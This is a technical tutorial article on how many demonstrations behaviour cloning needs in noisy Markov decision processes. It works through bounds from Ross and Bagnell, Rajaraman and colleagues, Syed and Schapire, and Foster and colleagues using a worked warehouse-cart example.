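# Imitation learning from a mentor's demonstrations in noisy environments: how many are needed, and what prior knowledge saves

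## The imitation problem and what counts as matching the mentor

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the apprentice, learns a task from examples of someone else, the mentor, doing it. The apprentice is given the situations the mentor met and what the mentor did in each, but no score. Engineers use the method where good behaviour is easy to show but hard to write down as a formula, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026). Its uses include self-driving cars, helicopter flight, computer games and text generation. The terms mentor and apprentice follow Syed and Schapire's *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* (2007). Most other authors use expert and learner.

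The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the mentor's action from the situation. It goes back to Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), which trained a small neural network on 1,200 simulated road images to steer a van. In his *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), the network learned from a human driver in under five minutes.

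One example can be enough for an apprentice if nothing in the task is random. Otherwise, the number needed depends on how long the task lasts, how predictable the mentor is and how many kinds of behaviour the apprentice has to tell apart. Prior knowledge can reduce that number.

### The setting

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a distribution for the first state. It also has transition probabilities P_h(x′ | x, a), the chance that action a in state x at step h leads to state x′, and a reward r_h(x, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

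An episode is one run through the task, and the horizon H is its number of steps. A policy π gives the probability π_h(a | x) of taking action a in state x at step h. It can be the same at every step (a stationary policy) or change with h. The mentor follows π*, and the apprentice learns a policy π̂. A demonstration is one complete episode of the mentor's states and actions, x₁, a₁, …, x_H, a_H, without the rewards. The apprentice receives n independent demonstrations.

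The value of a policy is its expected total reward,

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where the expectation averages over the luck of the environment and the policy's own random choices. The value gap is J(π*) − J(π̂), which Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, calls the imitation gap. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the mentor is optimal, so a gap of zero means "as good as the mentor", which may be some way from the best possible, and a negative gap means that the apprentice does better.

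The reward range R is the largest total reward possible in an episode, where the smallest is zero. If each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, R can be as large as H, the number of steps. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success at the end and nothing before, R is 1 however long the task lasts. Treating R and H separately lets us ask whether long tasks are hard because of their length or only because they offer more total reward.

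Sample complexity is the number of demonstrations needed to bring the value gap below a target ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) define it for single-step tasks and require the guarantee to hold for every environment, every mentor in the permitted set and every reward function, since the apprentice knows none of these. The failure probability δ allows for the chance that the demonstrations are unrepresentative.

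All this assumes that the apprentice sees everything the mentor acts on. When it does not, cloning can fail no matter how much data there is. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a driving example in which the record leaves out the deceleration of the car in front, and the cloned policy accelerates with probability one half.

A made-up task with fixed numbers lets us compare the bounds. A cart on a warehouse floor of 100 squares can move in four directions from each square.

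| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| States | 100 |
| Actions | 4 |
| Horizon H | 50 steps |
| Reward per step | between 0 and 1 |
| Reward range R | 50 |
| Target value gap ε | 5 |
| Failure probability δ | 0.05 |

The apprentice can lose up to a tenth of the reward range and still meet the target. A stationary deterministic policy for the cart consists of 100 choices among four actions, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ such policies, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If the policy can change from step to step, it consists of 5,000 choices, and there are 4⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible policies. Many bounds depend on the natural logarithm of the number of policies, which is about 139 for stationary policies and 6,931 for those that can change at each step.

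### Two sources of noise

The task has two sources of randomness, which affect the apprentice quite differently. The environment can be random, as when the cart starts on a random square, or heads north but slips and ends up east. The mentor can also choose at random, passing a pillar on the left on some runs and on the right on others.

Suppose first that the start is fixed, each action has one outcome, and the mentor always takes the same action in the same state. Then the mentor has only one possible episode, and a single demonstration records all of it. An apprentice can replay the recorded actions in order, without observing its state, and it will visit the same states as the mentor. The value gap is therefore exactly zero for any horizon and any number of states.

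Old Atari games, which come close to this case, show how brittle a memorised sequence is. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute, which follows the best sequence of actions it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. In the deterministic games it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix and 1,432 in Space Invaders, about twice the scores of DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen. The researchers then made the games repeat the player's previous action with 25% probability at each time step. The Brute's scores fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's went from 3,501 to 3,123 and from 673 to 687. The Brute finds its sequence by search, using the score, so these results are evidence about fixed sequences and not about imitation as such. Randomising only the start is a weaker test because, as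 *First return, then explore* (2020) points out, a random number of idle moves at the beginning leaves the rest of the game deterministic.

When outcomes are random, each demonstration shows what the mentor does in the states that chance happened to produce, and the apprentice's own run will produce others. One demonstration of the cart can visit at most 50 of the 100 squares. A square that the mentor reaches in one episode out of fifty is missing from a set of 50 demonstrations with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A random starting state is enough to leave harmful gaps in the demonstrations. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), construct an environment in which the apprentice stays in its starting state for the whole episode and only the mentor's action earns reward. If no demonstration began in that state, the apprentice has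 no example of which action to take at any of the H steps.

The states missing from the demonstrations are often the ones that matter. Pomerleau recognized in 1988, before the self-driving van had learned from any human, that a network trained only on accurate driving does not learn how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake.

A random mentor is a milder problem than it looks if the world is otherwise deterministic. Suppose the cart's floor is dry and its start is fixed, but the mentor's choices are random. The apprentice can pick one of its n demonstrations at random and replay it, receiving the same total reward as the mentor did on that run. The apprentice's value is therefore the average total reward over the n demonstrations. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, this average falls short of J(π*)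 by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²/R²). For the cart's numbers, 150 demonstrations bring that probability below 5%, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of squares. One demonstration is no longer enough, because it may record one of the mentor's bad runs. This method doesn't work on a slippery floor, because the replay fails as soon as the cart slips.

Text generation is close to this dry-floor case. As Joshi and colleagues note, each new word joins the text so far, so outcomes are deterministic. The noise comes from which prompt arrives and how the mentor words the answer. But replaying an old answer is of little use, because new prompts keep arriving.

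When both kinds of noise are present, the mentor's randomness affects how fast the guarantee improves with more demonstrations. For general policy classes, according to the summary in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the upper bound on the gap between learner and mentor shrinks in proportion to 1/n for deterministic mentors and 1/√n for random ones, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving the bound takes twice as many demonstrations with a deterministic mentor and four times as many with a random one.

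### Same actions, same episodes, same reward

"Acting like the mentor" can mean at least three things. In the strictest sense, the apprentice gives every action the same probability as the mentor does in every state. In a looser sense, the two produce the same distribution over whole episodes, so no observer could tell a collection of the apprentice's runs from the mentor's. In a still looser sense, they earn the same expected reward.

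Each of these implies the next. The probability of an episode is the product of the start probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on who is acting, so equal action probabilities give equal episode distributions. Expected reward is an average over episodes, so equal distributions give equal value for any reward function.

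The converse implications do not hold. If the mentor never enters some part of the warehouse, the apprentice can act in any way there without changing any episode. And if the routes left and right of the pillar give the same reward, an apprentice that always goes left earns as much as a mentor that chooses by coin toss, though their episodes differ. Joshi and colleagues give an extreme example, in which there are infinitely many questions and every answer to every question is correct. An apprentice then matches the mentor's reward with no demonstrations, but no number of demonstrations lets it match the mentor's distribution over answers.

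The right target depends on the use. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) draws the same distinction between tasks that need perfect imitation and tasks where a looser match will do. A game character that should play in the style of a particular person must match the mentor's distribution. For a mathematics problem with millions of valid write-ups, one correct solution is enough. Swamy and Joshi and colleagues both aim for equal value, and the value gap measures how far the learner is from that goal.

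But the apprentice doesn't know the reward. Swamy describes the natural way around this, which is to match the mentor's expected reward under every reward function that might be the true one. If that set is large, the loose target becomes strict again. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for going north from square 17 at step 30 and 0 otherwise. The apprentice and mentor then have equal expected reward only if they make that move at that step equally often. If this must hold for every square, action and step, and both policies look only at the current state and step, then the two must agree wherever the mentor goes, and their episode distributions must be equal. Aiming at reward alone therefore makes the problem easier only when the apprentice knows something about the reward.

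The proofs use approximate versions of these targets. Foster and colleagues show that the value gap is at most R times the probability that apprentice and mentor disagree anywhere in an episode. If both face the same random events, they pass through the same states and collect the same reward as long as their actions agree. The apprentice can lose reward only in episodes with a disagreement, and it loses at most R in each. For the cart, a 10% chance of any disagreement keeps the gap within 5. Spread over 50 steps, that allows an average error rate of only 0.2% per step on the states the mentor visits.

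This way of counting doesn't work when the mentor acts randomly. Two carts with the same policy, each tossing its own fair coin at every step, agree through all 50 steps with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, even though the value gap between them is zero. We therefore need to compare the distributions of the mentor's and the apprentice's episodes. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, and the value gap is at most R times this distance. For the cart, a distance of 0.1 is again enough.

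### What the apprentice has to work with

Rajaraman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. In the most common one, the apprentice has only recorded demonstrations and cannot try anything out before its policy goes into use. In another, it also has a model of the environment, meaning the start distribution and all transition probabilities, so it can work out where any policy would lead, including in states that no demonstration shows. This fits a robot with an accurate simulator and a goal that is hard to express as a reward.

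In the remaining kind, the apprentice starts without recordings, acts for n episodes, and asks the mentor what the mentor would do in each state it reaches. It can therefore ask about states that its own mistakes lead to. Swamy's classification also has an intermediate case, in which the apprentice can practise in the environment but has neither a written-out model nor a mentor to ask.

Prior knowledge is separate from access. Its most basic form is the policy class Π, the set of policies the apprentice considers, with log|Π| as the measure of its size. Realizability is the assumption that π* is in Π; when it fails, the class is misspecified. One way to keep the class small is parameter sharing, which means using the same learned parameters at every step. For the cart, this reduces log|Π| from 6,931 to 139. An apprentice can also give each policy a prior weight w(π), the probability before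 any demonstration that π is the mentor's. These weights might come from a rough idea of the reward, as in the value-based prior of Syed and Schapire, or from experience with other tasks and mentors. Knowledge of the environment, either of its transitions or of the features the reward depends on, also narrows the problem.

### Reading the bounds

Most of the numbers from theory are upper bounds, meaning that this many demonstrations are enough in every environment that meets the assumptions. A lower bound means that in some environment of the given size, no method can succeed with fewer. Neither is a forecast of how many demonstrations a particular warehouse will need. Rajaraman and colleagues caution that their bounds are worst-case and do not show that cloning beats other methods on the more structured problems that occur in practice.

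They also give an example in which the two differ greatly. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell had constructed an environment in which a policy that errs with probability 0.2% per step can lose on the order of H² × 0.002, which is 5 for a horizon of H = 50. Yet behaviour cloning solves this environment exactly from one demonstration.

The count n can also overstate how much the demonstrations teach. Every bound of this kind assumes that the demonstrations come from the environment in which the apprentice will act. *Physical AI* distinguishes variety across environments and objects from repeated demonstrations under the same conditions. A thousand recordings of one cart on one dry floor give the apprentice little information about a wet floor.

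## Copying observed actions and the cost of unseen states

The simplest apprentice keeps a table with one entry for each state at each step. The cart's table has 100 × 50 = 5,000 entries. If a demonstration shows the mentor in square 17 at step 30, the apprentice records the mentor's action and repeats it whenever it is in square 17 at step 30. Where the table is blank, the apprentice guesses. Seeing the mentor's action in square 17 at step 30 doesn't fill in any entry for step 31, because the mentor may follow a different rule at each step.

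If the mentor is deterministic, every filled entry is correct, so the apprentice can choose a wrong action only in states whose entries are blank. Its value gap depends on how often it reaches those states and how much value it loses by guessing wrong.

### The probability of an unseen state

Take a single step of the episode, and let p be the probability that the mentor is in a particular state at that step. All n demonstrations miss the state with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In a new episode, the mentor is there with probability p. The new episode is independent of the recorded ones, so the probability that the mentor lands in this state and no demonstration covers it is

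p(1 − p)ⁿ.

This is small for common states, because some demonstration almost certainly covers them, and small for very rare states, because the mentor hardly ever goes there. The states in between do the damage. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), the product is at most p·e^(−np), which is largest at p = 1/n and equals 1/(en) there. Adding up S states gives

expected probability of an unseen state at a given step ≤ S/(en).

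Rajaraman and colleagues use the same argument with the slightly looser constant 4/9 in place of 1/e (about 0.37). With 1/e, the bound for the cart is 37% after 100 demonstrations and 3.7% after 1,000. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, because seeing the mentor act once in a state is enough to identify the mentor's action there, however many are possible.

The bound is pessimistic for most environments. An environment reaches it only if each state has a probability of about 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so the worst environment for 1,000 demonstrations is not the worst for 10,000. Suppose the cart is equally likely to be on any of its 100 squares at every step. The probability that it is on an unseen square is then 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 0.2% after about 620 demonstrations. The general bound guarantees this only after about 18,400.

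### How one mistake can cost an episode

An error rate of 0.2% measured in the states that the mentor visits does not show how the apprentice will behave in other states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that ordinary supervised learning assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. In imitation, the apprentice's own actions determine which states it meets next, so one mistake can take it to states for which it has no examples.

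To bound the damage, let ε_h be the probability that the apprentice's action differs from the mentor's at step h, in states drawn from the mentor's episodes. Let ε be the average of these probabilities over the H steps. Until its first mistake, the apprentice goes exactly where the mentor would have gone under the same random events. The probability that the first mistake comes at step h is therefore at most ε_h. Now assume the worst, that the apprentice earns nothing from that step on. With rewards between 0 and 1, it loses at most H − h + 1. As Rajaraman and colleagues write the sum,

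value gap ≤ Hε₁ + (H − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_H ≤ H(ε₁ + … + ε_H) = εH².

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the reward a mistake can lose. At the same error rate per step, doubling the length of a task can quadruple the lost reward. For the cart, the target gap of 5 again allows an error rate of 0.2%.

Errors can also accumulate when every mistake can be recovered from. Sokolov's (2018) lecture slides, *Behavioral Cloning*, work through an example from Kääriäinen in which a program gives each word of a sentence one of two labels, using the previous word's label as a clue. In training it is given the correct previous label, but in use it has only its own prediction. Suppose every word has the same correct label, and the program gets the first one right and then repeats the previous label, except for a 0.2% chance of switching at each word. After a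 switch, it repeats the wrong label until it happens to switch back. Over the 50 words after the first, it makes about 2.4 errors on average, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own word.

### How many demonstrations are enough

The apprentice errs only in unseen states, so its expected error rate is at most S/(en). Putting this into the εH² bound gives

expected value gap ≤ SH²/(en).

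This is the upper bound of Rajaraman and colleagues for deterministic mentors, which they state as SH²/n up to a constant. For the cart it requires

n ≥ 100 × 2,500 / (e × 5) ≈ 18,400 demonstrations.

With fewer than about 1,840 demonstrations, the bound exceeds 50, the maximum total reward, so it guarantees nothing. The bound holds whatever the apprentice does in states where it never saw the mentor act, even if it always goes north or picks a direction at random.

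With 18,400 demonstrations, the gap stays below 5 on average over all the sets of demonstrations the apprentice might have received, but an unlucky set can produce a larger gap. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Rajaraman and colleagues add 3√S·ln(H/δ)/n to their bound on the error rate. With δ = 0.05, the requirement for the cart rises to about 126,000 demonstrations, more than four fifths of which are due to the added term. Much of the increase comes from the method of proof, since a different argument below gives a smaller number for the same apprentice.

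Theoretical guarantees are much stronger when the mentor's actions are recorded along with the states. Rajaraman and colleagues compare their result with a guarantee for FAIL, a 2019 algorithm that uses only the states the mentor passed through. FAIL's bound on the gap is of order √(SAH⁵/n), where A is the number of actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the cart would need five billion demonstrations to bring this bound below 5. The two settings aren't strictly comparable, because FAIL also assumes that the reward depends only on the state.

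*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) derives a guarantee for deterministic mentors in another way. It compares whole episodes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution predicts samples from another. The error rate per step is at most this divergence divided by H, so Ross and Bagnell's inequality bounds the gap by H times the divergence. The inequality's other factor of H is included in the divergence, which measures error over the whole episode instead of per step.

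### Why Ross and Bagnell's example does not settle the matter

Ross and Bagnell constructed an environment in which the loss reaches εH², so a tighter proof could not remove the H² from the upper bound. In Sokolov's description, the environment has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂. The mentor starts in s₀, takes action a₁, and spends the rest of the episode in s₁ taking action a₂. It never enters s₂, where it would take a₁.

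Suppose an apprentice takes the wrong action in s₀ with probability εH and takes a₂ everywhere else. It makes no mistakes in s₁, and the mentor spends only one of its H steps in s₀, so the apprentice's average error rate on the mentor's states is εH × 1/H = ε. But a mistake in s₀ sends the apprentice to s₂, where it acts wrongly until the end. It therefore loses all H steps with probability εH, for an expected loss of εH².

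Sokolov remarks that cloning could have produced this apprentice, since its error rate is only ε. This is true of a learner that settles for a small error rate, such as a classifier that stops training early, but not of the apprentice with the table, which needs only one demonstration, as Rajaraman and colleagues observed. That demonstration contains the mentor's action in s₀ and in s₁ (with a₂ recorded at every later step), so the apprentice never reaches s₂. The example proves that *some* policy with error rate ε loses εH², but it doesn't show that n demonstrations would leave an apprentice with that policy. A proof that the demonstrations themselves are insufficient must show that every method of learning from them fails.

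### An environment that defeats every method

Rajaraman and colleagues give such a proof. Their environment depends on n, the number of demonstrations the apprentice will receive. In the warehouse version, one of the 100 squares is a pit, where no episode starts. Another 98 are rare, each with a starting probability of 1/(n + 1), and the last square is common and has the remaining probability.

In every square except the pit, exactly one action is right at each step, and the mentor always takes it. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the cart to a new square drawn from the starting distribution. Any other action gives no reward and drops the cart into the pit, where it stays without reward until the episode ends. The mentor therefore receives the maximum total reward of 50.

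The right action for each square and step is drawn independently and uniformly at random from the four actions, so seeing what the mentor does in one square at one step gives no information about any other entry in the table. Every way of filling in the unseen entries fits the demonstrations equally well, so any algorithm has a one in four chance of being right on each of them.

Unseen squares are also as common as they can be, because each rare square has probability 1/(n + 1), the value of p that maximises p(1 − p)ⁿ. The mentor's square is drawn afresh at every step, so all n demonstrations miss a given rare square at a given step with probability (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ, which is always more than 1/e. The expected probability of landing in an unseen square is therefore at least (S − 2)/(e(n + 1)), nearly the same as the S/(en) in the upper bound.

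Over the first half of the episode, the apprentice meets an unseen square with probability of order SH/n. It guesses wrong there with probability 1 − 1/A and loses at least about H/2 in reward, so its expected loss is of order SH²/n. This is an average over randomly drawn mentors, and at least one mentor must produce a loss at least as large as the average. Every method therefore has an expected gap of order SH²/n or worse for some environment and deterministic mentor. In the worst case, no method can improve on copying and guessing by more than a constant factor.

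For the cart, we can calculate the expected gap directly. The apprentice earns the reward at step t only if it has acted correctly at every step up to t. The probability of this is (1 − g)ᵗ on average, where g is three quarters of the probability of an unseen square. The expected gap is 50 minus the sum of these probabilities over the 50 steps, and it falls to 5 with about 6,400 demonstrations.

The upper bound can also be tightened. Because S/(en) limits the error rate at each step separately, we can replace H² = 2,500 with the original sum of weights, 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275, which lowers the requirement from 18,400 demonstrations to about 9,400. For a task of this size in which the mentor may change its rule at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for an average gap of 5 in the worst case is therefore between 6,400 and 9,400.

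The argument requires irreversible mistakes and a mentor whose rule changes from step to step, conditions that many real tasks don't meet. If a wrong action lost only that step's reward and the cart then carried on from a new square, an error rate of 0.2% would reduce the reward by 0.1 per episode instead of up to 5. If the mentor's rule were the same at every step, n demonstrations would give 50n chances to see each rare square, and the probability of missing one would be about e⁻⁵⁰. An apprentice that knows the rule is constant can pool its observations across steps, which greatly improves the dependence on horizon. Knowing the transitions would also help, since the apprentice could work out which action avoids the pit. Asking the mentor questions during practice does not improve the worst-case rate.

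### From a table to a classifier

A table does not work when the states are camera images, because the same image never comes up twice. *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010) replaces the table with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new ones. The examples are states, labelled with the mentor's actions. The apprentice trains a separate classifier for each step, and each demonstration provides one independent example for each classifier. The set of states can be infinite, provided that the rules the classifier can learn are limited enough.

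A standard argument shows how the set of rules takes over the role of S. Suppose the apprentice considers F candidate rules for each step, and the deterministic mentor follows one of them. A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with all n demonstrations with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are F rules at each of H steps, so with probability at least 1 − δ no such rule survives once

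n ≥ (ln F + ln(H/δ)) / ε.

If all 4¹⁰⁰ possible rules are allowed at each step of the cart's task, ln F is about 139, and the formula gives about 72,800 demonstrations for an error rate of 0.2% at 95% confidence. This figure also applies to the table-keeping apprentice, which always picks a surviving rule, and it improves on the 126,000 above. If the apprentice knew beforehand that the mentor followed one of 1,000 rules at each step, about 6,900 demonstrations would be enough.

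Syed and Schapire then ask how much value the apprentice loses if its classifiers have an error rate of at most ε at every step. Unlike Ross and Bagnell, they don't require the mentor to be deterministic, and the loss depends heavily on the mentor. Their results for the cart, with rewards of at most 1 per step, are as follows.

| Mentor | Bound on the value gap | Error rate that keeps the cart's gap within 5 |
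|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | εH² | 1 in 500 |
| Optimal, possibly random | 4εH³ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any | 2√ε·H² | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The bound for deterministic mentors is the same as Ross and Bagnell's. It comes from a lemma about an apprentice that matches the mentor's action probabilities exactly in all but a fraction ε of the states at each step.

The square root appears because a classifier that always picks the same action in a state can't match a mentor whose actions there vary. Syed and Schapire use a threshold ε₁ to divide the states into two groups. In the first, the mentor takes the apprentice's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁, and ignoring the mentor's other choices adds at most ε₁H² to the apprentice's loss. The remaining states make up at most a fraction ε/ε₁ of the mentor's visits, since otherwise the classifier's error rate would exceed ε, and they add at most (ε/ε₁)H².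 The total is smallest when ε₁ = √ε, which gives 2√ε·H².

If the mentor is optimal, ignoring its occasional choices does less harm, because those choices cannot lead to more than the optimal value. The bound is then proportional to ε instead of √ε, but gains a factor of H. For a mentor whose value is Δ below the optimum, the bound becomes 4εH³ + Δ. Syed and Schapire conclude that good mentors are easier to imitate as well as more worth imitating, because halving the error rate halves the part of the bound that depends on it, whereas for an arbitrary mentor the error rate must fall to a quarter to achieve the same reduction. However, this compares two upper bounds and does not prove that imitating a mediocre mentor takes more demonstrations.

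Both bounds are also useful only if the mentor is almost deterministic. They fall below H, the most the apprentice could lose, only when ε is less than 1/(4H²), or 1 in 10,000 for the cart. If the mentor departs from its usual action at random once in every 1,000 steps, no classifier that picks a single action can get its error rate below 0.1%, however many demonstrations it is trained on. At that rate the bound is 158 for an arbitrary mentor and 500 for an optimal one, in a task where the total reward is at most 50.

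In Syed and Schapire's example, an optimal mentor tosses a coin between two equally good actions in every state, as when the cart can pass the pillar on either side. An apprentice that always picks one of the two actions is also optimal, yet its error rate is one half. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid relying on the error rate by having the apprentice copy how often the mentor took each action. For a finite set of states, this restores the SH²/n rate up to a logarithmic factor, even when the mentor is random.

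## Cloning by maximum likelihood and the role of episode length

If we know in advance that the mentor follows the same rule at every step, the apprentice's table needs only one entry per square, rather than one for every square and step. A mentor that heads north from square 17 at step 30 will also do so at step 31. The cart's table then shrinks from 5,000 entries to 100, and a single demonstration can fill up to 50 of them. Foster and colleagues studied how far such knowledge reduces the effect of episode length. They proved that for deterministic mentors, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the size of the policy class and the reward range, with no separate dependence on the number of steps.

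### Choosing the most probable policy

Their result concerns log-loss cloning, in which the apprentice picks the policy in Π under which the demonstrated actions are most probable. In practice it minimises the sum, over all demonstrations and steps, of

log(1 / π_h(a_h | x_h)).

A policy that gives a demonstrated action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.5 adds 0.69. A single demonstrated action that the policy would never take makes the sum infinite and rules the policy out.

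The probability of a whole demonstration also depends on the environment. It is the product

P(x₁) · π₁(a₁ | x₁) · P₁(x₂ | x₁, a₁) · π₂(a₂ | x₂) · …

The apprentice doesn't know the transition probabilities and doesn't need them. Suppose the cart slips in one demonstration, and the chance of that slip was 0.1. This factor of 0.1 multiplies the probability of the demonstration under every candidate policy, so it doesn't affect which policy makes the demonstrations most probable. The same is true of every other start and transition probability, so the policy that makes the actions most probable also makes the complete episodes most probable. Log-loss cloning is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of the mentor's distribution over episodes, even though the apprentice never models the environment.

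When every candidate policy is deterministic, as in the cart's policy class, each gives a demonstrated action a probability of 1 or 0. The apprentice then picks any policy that matches all the demonstrations, which amounts to filling in a table with one entry per square. Log loss differs from counting errors when the class includes random policies, such as neural networks that output a probability for each action.

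Language models learn from text in the same way, with each new token (a word or part of a word) as an action. Foster and colleagues point out that next-token prediction, the standard objective for training these models, is exactly log-loss cloning. Results about the horizon therefore also apply to the length of a text.

### How close the episodes come

To measure how good the estimate is, we need a distance between the apprentice's episodes and the mentor's. Write P_π(τ) for the probability of episode τ when π acts. The squared Hellinger distance is

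D²(π̂, π*) = Σ_τ ( √P_π̂(τ) − √P_π*(τ) )².

The squared distance is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 2 when no episode is possible under both. Suppose the floor under the cart is dry, the mentor always passes the pillar on the left, and the apprentice passes it on the right in 10% of episodes but otherwise acts like the mentor. There are only two possible episodes, and the squared distance is (1 − √0.9)² + (√0.1)², or about 0.103. The second term, which comes from the episode the mentor would never produce, contributes 0.1 of this.

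Foster and colleagues apply a standard guarantee for maximum likelihood. If the mentor's policy is in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(π̂, π*) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The proof considers a candidate π at squared distance D² from the mentor's policy π*, and the square root of the likelihood ratio, √(P_π(τ)/P_π*(τ)), on one of the mentor's episodes. The average of this square root is Σ√(P_π(τ)·P_π*(τ)), which equals 1 − D²/2. The product of the square roots over n independent demonstrations therefore has average (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). The apprentice can prefer π to the mentor's policy only if this product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is no larger than the product's average, so it is at most e^(−nD²/2). If D² exceeds 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, this bound is below δ/|Π|, so the probabilities for all such candidates add up to less than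 δ.

The horizon does not appear in this argument because each complete episode counts as one observation. For the cart with one rule for all steps, log|Π| is about 139 and the bound is 283/n, so 2,830 demonstrations bring the squared distance below 0.1.

### From distance to lost reward

To turn this distance into a value gap without reintroducing the horizon, Foster and colleagues use the probability that two policies disagree at least once in an episode. Let ρ(π ‖ π′) be this probability when π acts and π′ only selects the action it would take in each state along the way.

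The proof starts from the bound in the first section, by which the value gap is at most R·ρ(π* ‖ π̂).

The paper then shows that ρ(π* ‖ π̂) = ρ(π̂ ‖ π*), so it makes no difference which of the two policies is acting. The probability of an episode in which both choose the same action at every step is the product of the start probability, the transition probabilities and both policies' action probabilities. This product is the same whichever policy acts, so the probabilities of full agreement and of at least one disagreement are the same too.

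This is how the proof avoids the compounding of errors. Error rates per step lack this symmetry because they depend on whose states they are averaged over. In Ross and Bagnell's three-state environment, the apprentice has an average error rate of ε on the mentor's states but about εH on its own states, because a wrong first action leads to wrong actions for the rest of the episode. The probability of at least one disagreement during an episode is εH in both cases.

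The last step uses the assumption that the mentor is deterministic. An episode in which the apprentice departs from the mentor's action has zero probability when the mentor acts. Its term in the squared Hellinger distance is therefore (√P_π̂(τ) − 0)², which is just its probability under the apprentice. Adding up these terms gives ρ(π̂ ‖ π*), so this probability is at most D². Foster and colleagues go through a related distance and state the inequality with a factor of 4, which gives

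value gap ≤ R·ρ(π* ‖ π̂) = R·ρ(π̂ ‖ π*) ≤ 4R·D²(π̂, π*).

The square matters because, for arbitrary distributions, a squared distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most 0.1. A bound on the gap derived this way would shrink like 1/√n instead of 1/n. When the mentor chooses at random, the bound does include a 1/√n term, whose size depends on how much the mentor's choices affect its reward.

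The bound also can't be much improved if the reward is arbitrary. For any environment and any two policies, Foster and colleagues construct a reward function with range R for which the value gap is at least R·D²/6. In their construction, the reward at a step can depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far.

### What the bound says about length

Combining the two results gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

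value gap ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

For the cart with one rule for all steps, this requires

n ≥ 8 × 50 × 142.3 / 5 ≈ 11,400 demonstrations.

Much of this number comes from loose constants. When all the candidates are deterministic, a more direct proof repeats the previous section's elimination argument with whole episodes instead of single steps. It rules out every policy that disagrees with the mentor in more than a tenth of episodes once n ≥ (R/ε)·log(|Π|/δ), or about 1,420 demonstrations. The earlier figure is larger because its theorem also covers classes containing random policies.

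For the same cart, class and apprentice, the older per-step analysis requires about 70,800 demonstrations, 50 times as many as 1,420. It combines two worst cases that can't happen together, by assuming that errors are as hard to detect as if they were bunched in a few episodes and as harmful as if they were spread across many. Suppose a candidate policy has an average error rate of 0.2% per step. If its errors all fall in the same few episodes, only one demonstration in 500 exposes the policy, but only one episode in 500 goes wrong. If there is at most one error in any episode, a tenth of all episodes contain an error that could ruin them, but a tenth of the demonstrations also expose the policy, so the apprentice discards it 50 times sooner.

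Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can avoid a gap of order SH²/n. This is consistent with the bound because their mentor may follow a different rule at every step, which makes log|Π| proportional to H. One factor of H then comes from the reward range and the other from the size of the class. The table applies the bound to longer versions of the cart's task. The target gap is 0.1 when the only reward is 1 for success at the end, and 5 when each step gives a reward of up to 1.

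| Steps | One rule, reward at the end | One rule, reward at each step | Separate rules, reward at the end | Separate rules, reward at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11,400 | 11,400 | 555,000 | 555,000 |
| 100 | 11,400 | 22,800 | 1.11 million | 2.22 million |
| 200 | 11,400 | 45,500 | 2.22 million | 8.87 million |

With one rule and a reward at the end, episode length does not affect the number of demonstrations needed. With one rule and a reward at each step, the number grows in proportion to H, but only because the target loss stays at 5 while the total reward grows. If the apprentice may lose a tenth of the total reward, 11,400 demonstrations are enough at any length. The number grows quadratically only with both separate rules and a reward at each step. For separate rules, the whole-episode argument hardly reduces the number. Its direct form gives about 69,300 demonstrations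 for 50 steps, compared with 72,800 from the per-step elimination argument.

A policy can depend on time and still benefit, as long as the same parameters govern every step. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, meets this condition because it uses one set of weights at every position in the text. Its weights are continuous, so its policy class is infinite, and Foster and colleagues replace |Π| with the number of policies needed to approximate every member of the class. The approximation has to be H times finer than for a single step, because small differences add up over the episode. For a simple class with d parameters, this gives a squared distance of order d·log(Hn/δ)/n, which depends only logarithmically on the horizon. For richer classes, which no fixed number of parameters can describe, the dependence on H can be polynomial.

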